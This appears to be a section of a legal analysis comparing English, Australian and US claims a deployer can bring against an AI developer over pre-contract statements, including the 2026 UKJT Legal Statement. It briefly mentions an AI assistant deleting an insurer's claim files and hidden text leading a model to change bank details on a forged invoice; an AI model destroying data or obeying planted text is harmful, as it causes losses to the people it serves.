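Four claims let a deployer sue on a statement that was not a promise. Opinion and puffery still matter in all of them.

| Claim | Is opinion a defence? | Is puffery? | Can contract terms exclude the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2(1), Misrepresentation Act 1967 | Yes, unless the speaker did not hold it or it implied false facts | Yes | Only if the term is reasonable |
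| Negligent misstatement in England | Less often, because a careless opinion can be enough | Yes | Often, but a business's disclaimer must be reasonable |
| Section 18, Australian Consumer Law | Yes, if the speaker held it and had the basis it implied | Usually | No, though a clear disclaimer may stop a statement from misleading anyone |
| Negligent misrepresentation in the United States | Usually, except where the speaker had special knowledge | Yes | It varies by state, and specific wording works better than a general merger clause |

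### Section 2(1)

Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a customer that signed because of the developer's false statement can recover its loss without proving carelessness. The developer avoids liability only if it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, until the contract was made. A developer whose tests reveal a new weakness after it answers the questionnaire should therefore correct its answer before the contract is signed. Placing the burden of proof on the developer helps the customer a great deal, because the developer holds the test records.

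The defence can fail even when the speaker is honest. Estates Gazette reports that in *Cemp v Dentsply* a seller's solicitors said certain deeds were not available for inspection. The solicitors had the deeds in their own storage system but had lost track of them. When a neighbour's rights came to light, the buyer had to redesign its building, and it recovered damages. A sales engineer who gives an assurance without checking what the company's safety team has already found is in a similar position.

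The damages are surprisingly generous. In Estates Gazette's *Pankhania and another v Hackney London Borough Council and another*, the judge awarded £500,000 and held that section 2(1) uses the same measure as fraud. He followed *Royscot v Rogerson* (1991), in which the Court of Appeal relied on the Act's wording that the speaker "shall be so liable". The House of Lords' *Smith New Court Securities Ltd. v. Citibank N.A* (1997) shows how much that measure can cover. Smith bought shares in Ferranti for about £23.1 million after a Citibank employee lied about rival bidders, then had to sell them for £11.8 million after an unconnected fraud on Ferranti came to light. The Court of Appeal awarded only £1.2 million, the amount by which the lie had inflated the price, but the House of Lords awarded the whole loss of about £11.35 million.

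So a developer that carelessly misstated how long it keeps data might also have to pay for the value the system lost when an unrelated security flaw appeared. Academic lawyers have criticised *Royscot* for treating carelessness like fraud, and Lord Steyn declined in *Smith New Court* to say whether it was right, so a developer with enough at stake might persuade the Supreme Court to overrule it. A court can also reduce the damages if the customer was careless, according to the annotated copy of the Act on PacLII, an online law library.

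Section 2(1) applies only to a misrepresentation by "another party" to the contract, so a deployer that buys through a cloud platform and has no contract with the developer cannot use it against the developer. A developer that makes the platform's customers accept its own terms may lose this protection, because the terms make it a party to a contract with them. An entire agreement clause in those terms may stop an engineer's email from binding the developer as a promise, but the customer can still sue on the email as a misrepresentation. If the terms choose Irish law, an almost identical rule in Ireland's 1980 Act applies.

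A non-reliance clause might still defeat the claim. DLA Piper's *Pre contractual misrepresentation no escaping reasonableness* suggests that the usual clause will probably be reasonable between sophisticated parties with proper advice.

### Negligent misstatement and the 2026 Legal Statement

A deployer without a contract can sue for negligent misstatement if the developer owed it a duty of care. For purely financial loss, it normally has to show that the developer took on responsibility for the statement and that the deployer reasonably relied on it. The claim comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), in which a bank gave a careless credit reference for a customer but avoided liability because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Esso was also liable for negligent misstatement over its forecast to Mardon. The speaker normally pays only for the consequences of the information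 being wrong, so a deployer, unlike Smith, could not recover for an unrelated flaw.

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its *Legal Statement* on liability for AI harms under English private law. The statement does not bind courts, but the taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who wrote the *Glossop* judgment, and judges are likely to take it seriously. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its view that contract will generally be "the primary basis on which liability for harm is allocated" in an AI supply chain. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it does not cover how AI affects the formation of contracts.

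Where there is no contract, the taskforce thinks a foundation-model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that customers can use such a model in so many ways that any one use may be hard to foresee. A deployer's questionnaire partly removes this difficulty, because a developer that has read a description of a tenants' helpline and replied that the model suits it can hardly call the helpline unforeseeable.

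The taskforce also thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The insurer whose assistant deleted its claim files could argue that the deletion was foreseeable, since OpenAI itself measures how often its models destroy data. But Freshfields presents the taskforce's view as addressing what breaks the chain of causation, so the insurer would still need to show a duty of care.

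Misuse by outsiders weighs against holding the developer liable. The taskforce compares a developer with a knife maker, who is not normally liable for a stabbing. On that reasoning, the freight company that lost £400,000 to a forged invoice would struggle to recover from the developer unless the developer could and should have prevented the attack.

According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also says that a business may make implied representations about how its chatbot was developed, how well it was tested or how accurate it is. This may be so even if the business avoids responsibility for what the chatbot writes by labeling the output as AI-generated and unreviewed. Implied representations could help a deployer that has no email to rely on, because English collateral contracts need an actual statement. The deployer would still have to prove what a reasonable customer would have inferred,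 which would be difficult if the developer had published candid test results.

The taskforce expects the usual causation test, whether the loss would have happened without the breach, to work in most AI cases. Courts can compare runs with different inputs or safeguards, and can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records caused the uncertainty. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version also accepts that, in limited cases, it may be enough that the breach materially contributed to the harm. Commercial users may have their damages reduced if they ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

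### Australia and the United States

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. Businesses as well as consumers can sue under it, without proving a promise, carelessness or a contract with the speaker. A deployer can therefore sue a developer whose model it bought from a cloud platform. The section can apply even if the contract chooses Californian law. Under section 4, a statement about the future is misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it, and a speaker that produces no evidence of its grounds is taken to have had none.

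Blakney, whose boat never reached its "estimated" 15 miles an hour, would have had a real chance under these rules, because the boat builders would have had to show how they arrived at the figure. But damages usually follow the £0.4 million approach, and a court may reduce them if the deployer failed to take reasonable care of its own interests. A developer cannot contract out of section 18, but judges have disagreed about whether a clause can limit how much it pays.

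Most American states recognise negligent misrepresentation in some form. Many follow the Restatement, an influential summary of the law. Under it, someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business is liable for losses caused by justifiable reliance on it. The Restatement excludes damages for the benefit of the bargain, so the energy supplier's claim would again start at £0.4 million. If the supplier could instead prove an express warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code, its claim would start at £0.9 million.

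State law can restrict negligent misrepresentation claims. New York requires a special relationship close to privity, California generally excludes predictions, and many states have an economic loss rule that limits disappointed buyers to contract claims. The negligent misrepresentation claim that survived in Kahn v Anthropic concerned a definite number on a sales page.

### How much work is left for the collateral contract

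Courts once found collateral contracts partly to get round the rule that an honest misstatement gave no damages. An English customer can now recover for a careless misstatement, and an Australian one for a misleading statement even if it was made with care. A customer that deals directly with the developer and complains of a false statement about the present therefore usually doesn't need a collateral contract. In England, section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 requires the developer to prove that it reasonably believed the statement. A claim under that section survives a plain entire agreement clause, and once a liability cap applies, the damages are often about the same as for breach of a collateral contract.

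In England, a deployer that bought through a reseller must either prove a promise or persuade a court that a general-purpose developer owed it a duty of care, which the taskforce thinks courts will seldom find. If the developer was careful and the model failed anyway, the deployer cannot recover in negligence, and its only claim may be on a promise. If the developer promised that hidden text would not change bank details, the freight company could also claim for the forged invoice itself, because the promise covered that event. A deployer's own carelessness reduces its damages in negligence but not for breach of a strict promise, though a deployer that ignored obvious errors might still fail to show that the breach caused its later losses.

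If a developer assures customers about its future conduct, such as how long a model will stay available, and then honestly changes its plans, a customer can probably recover only if the assurance was a contractual promise. The exception is Australia, where the developer would have to show that it had reasonable grounds for the statement.
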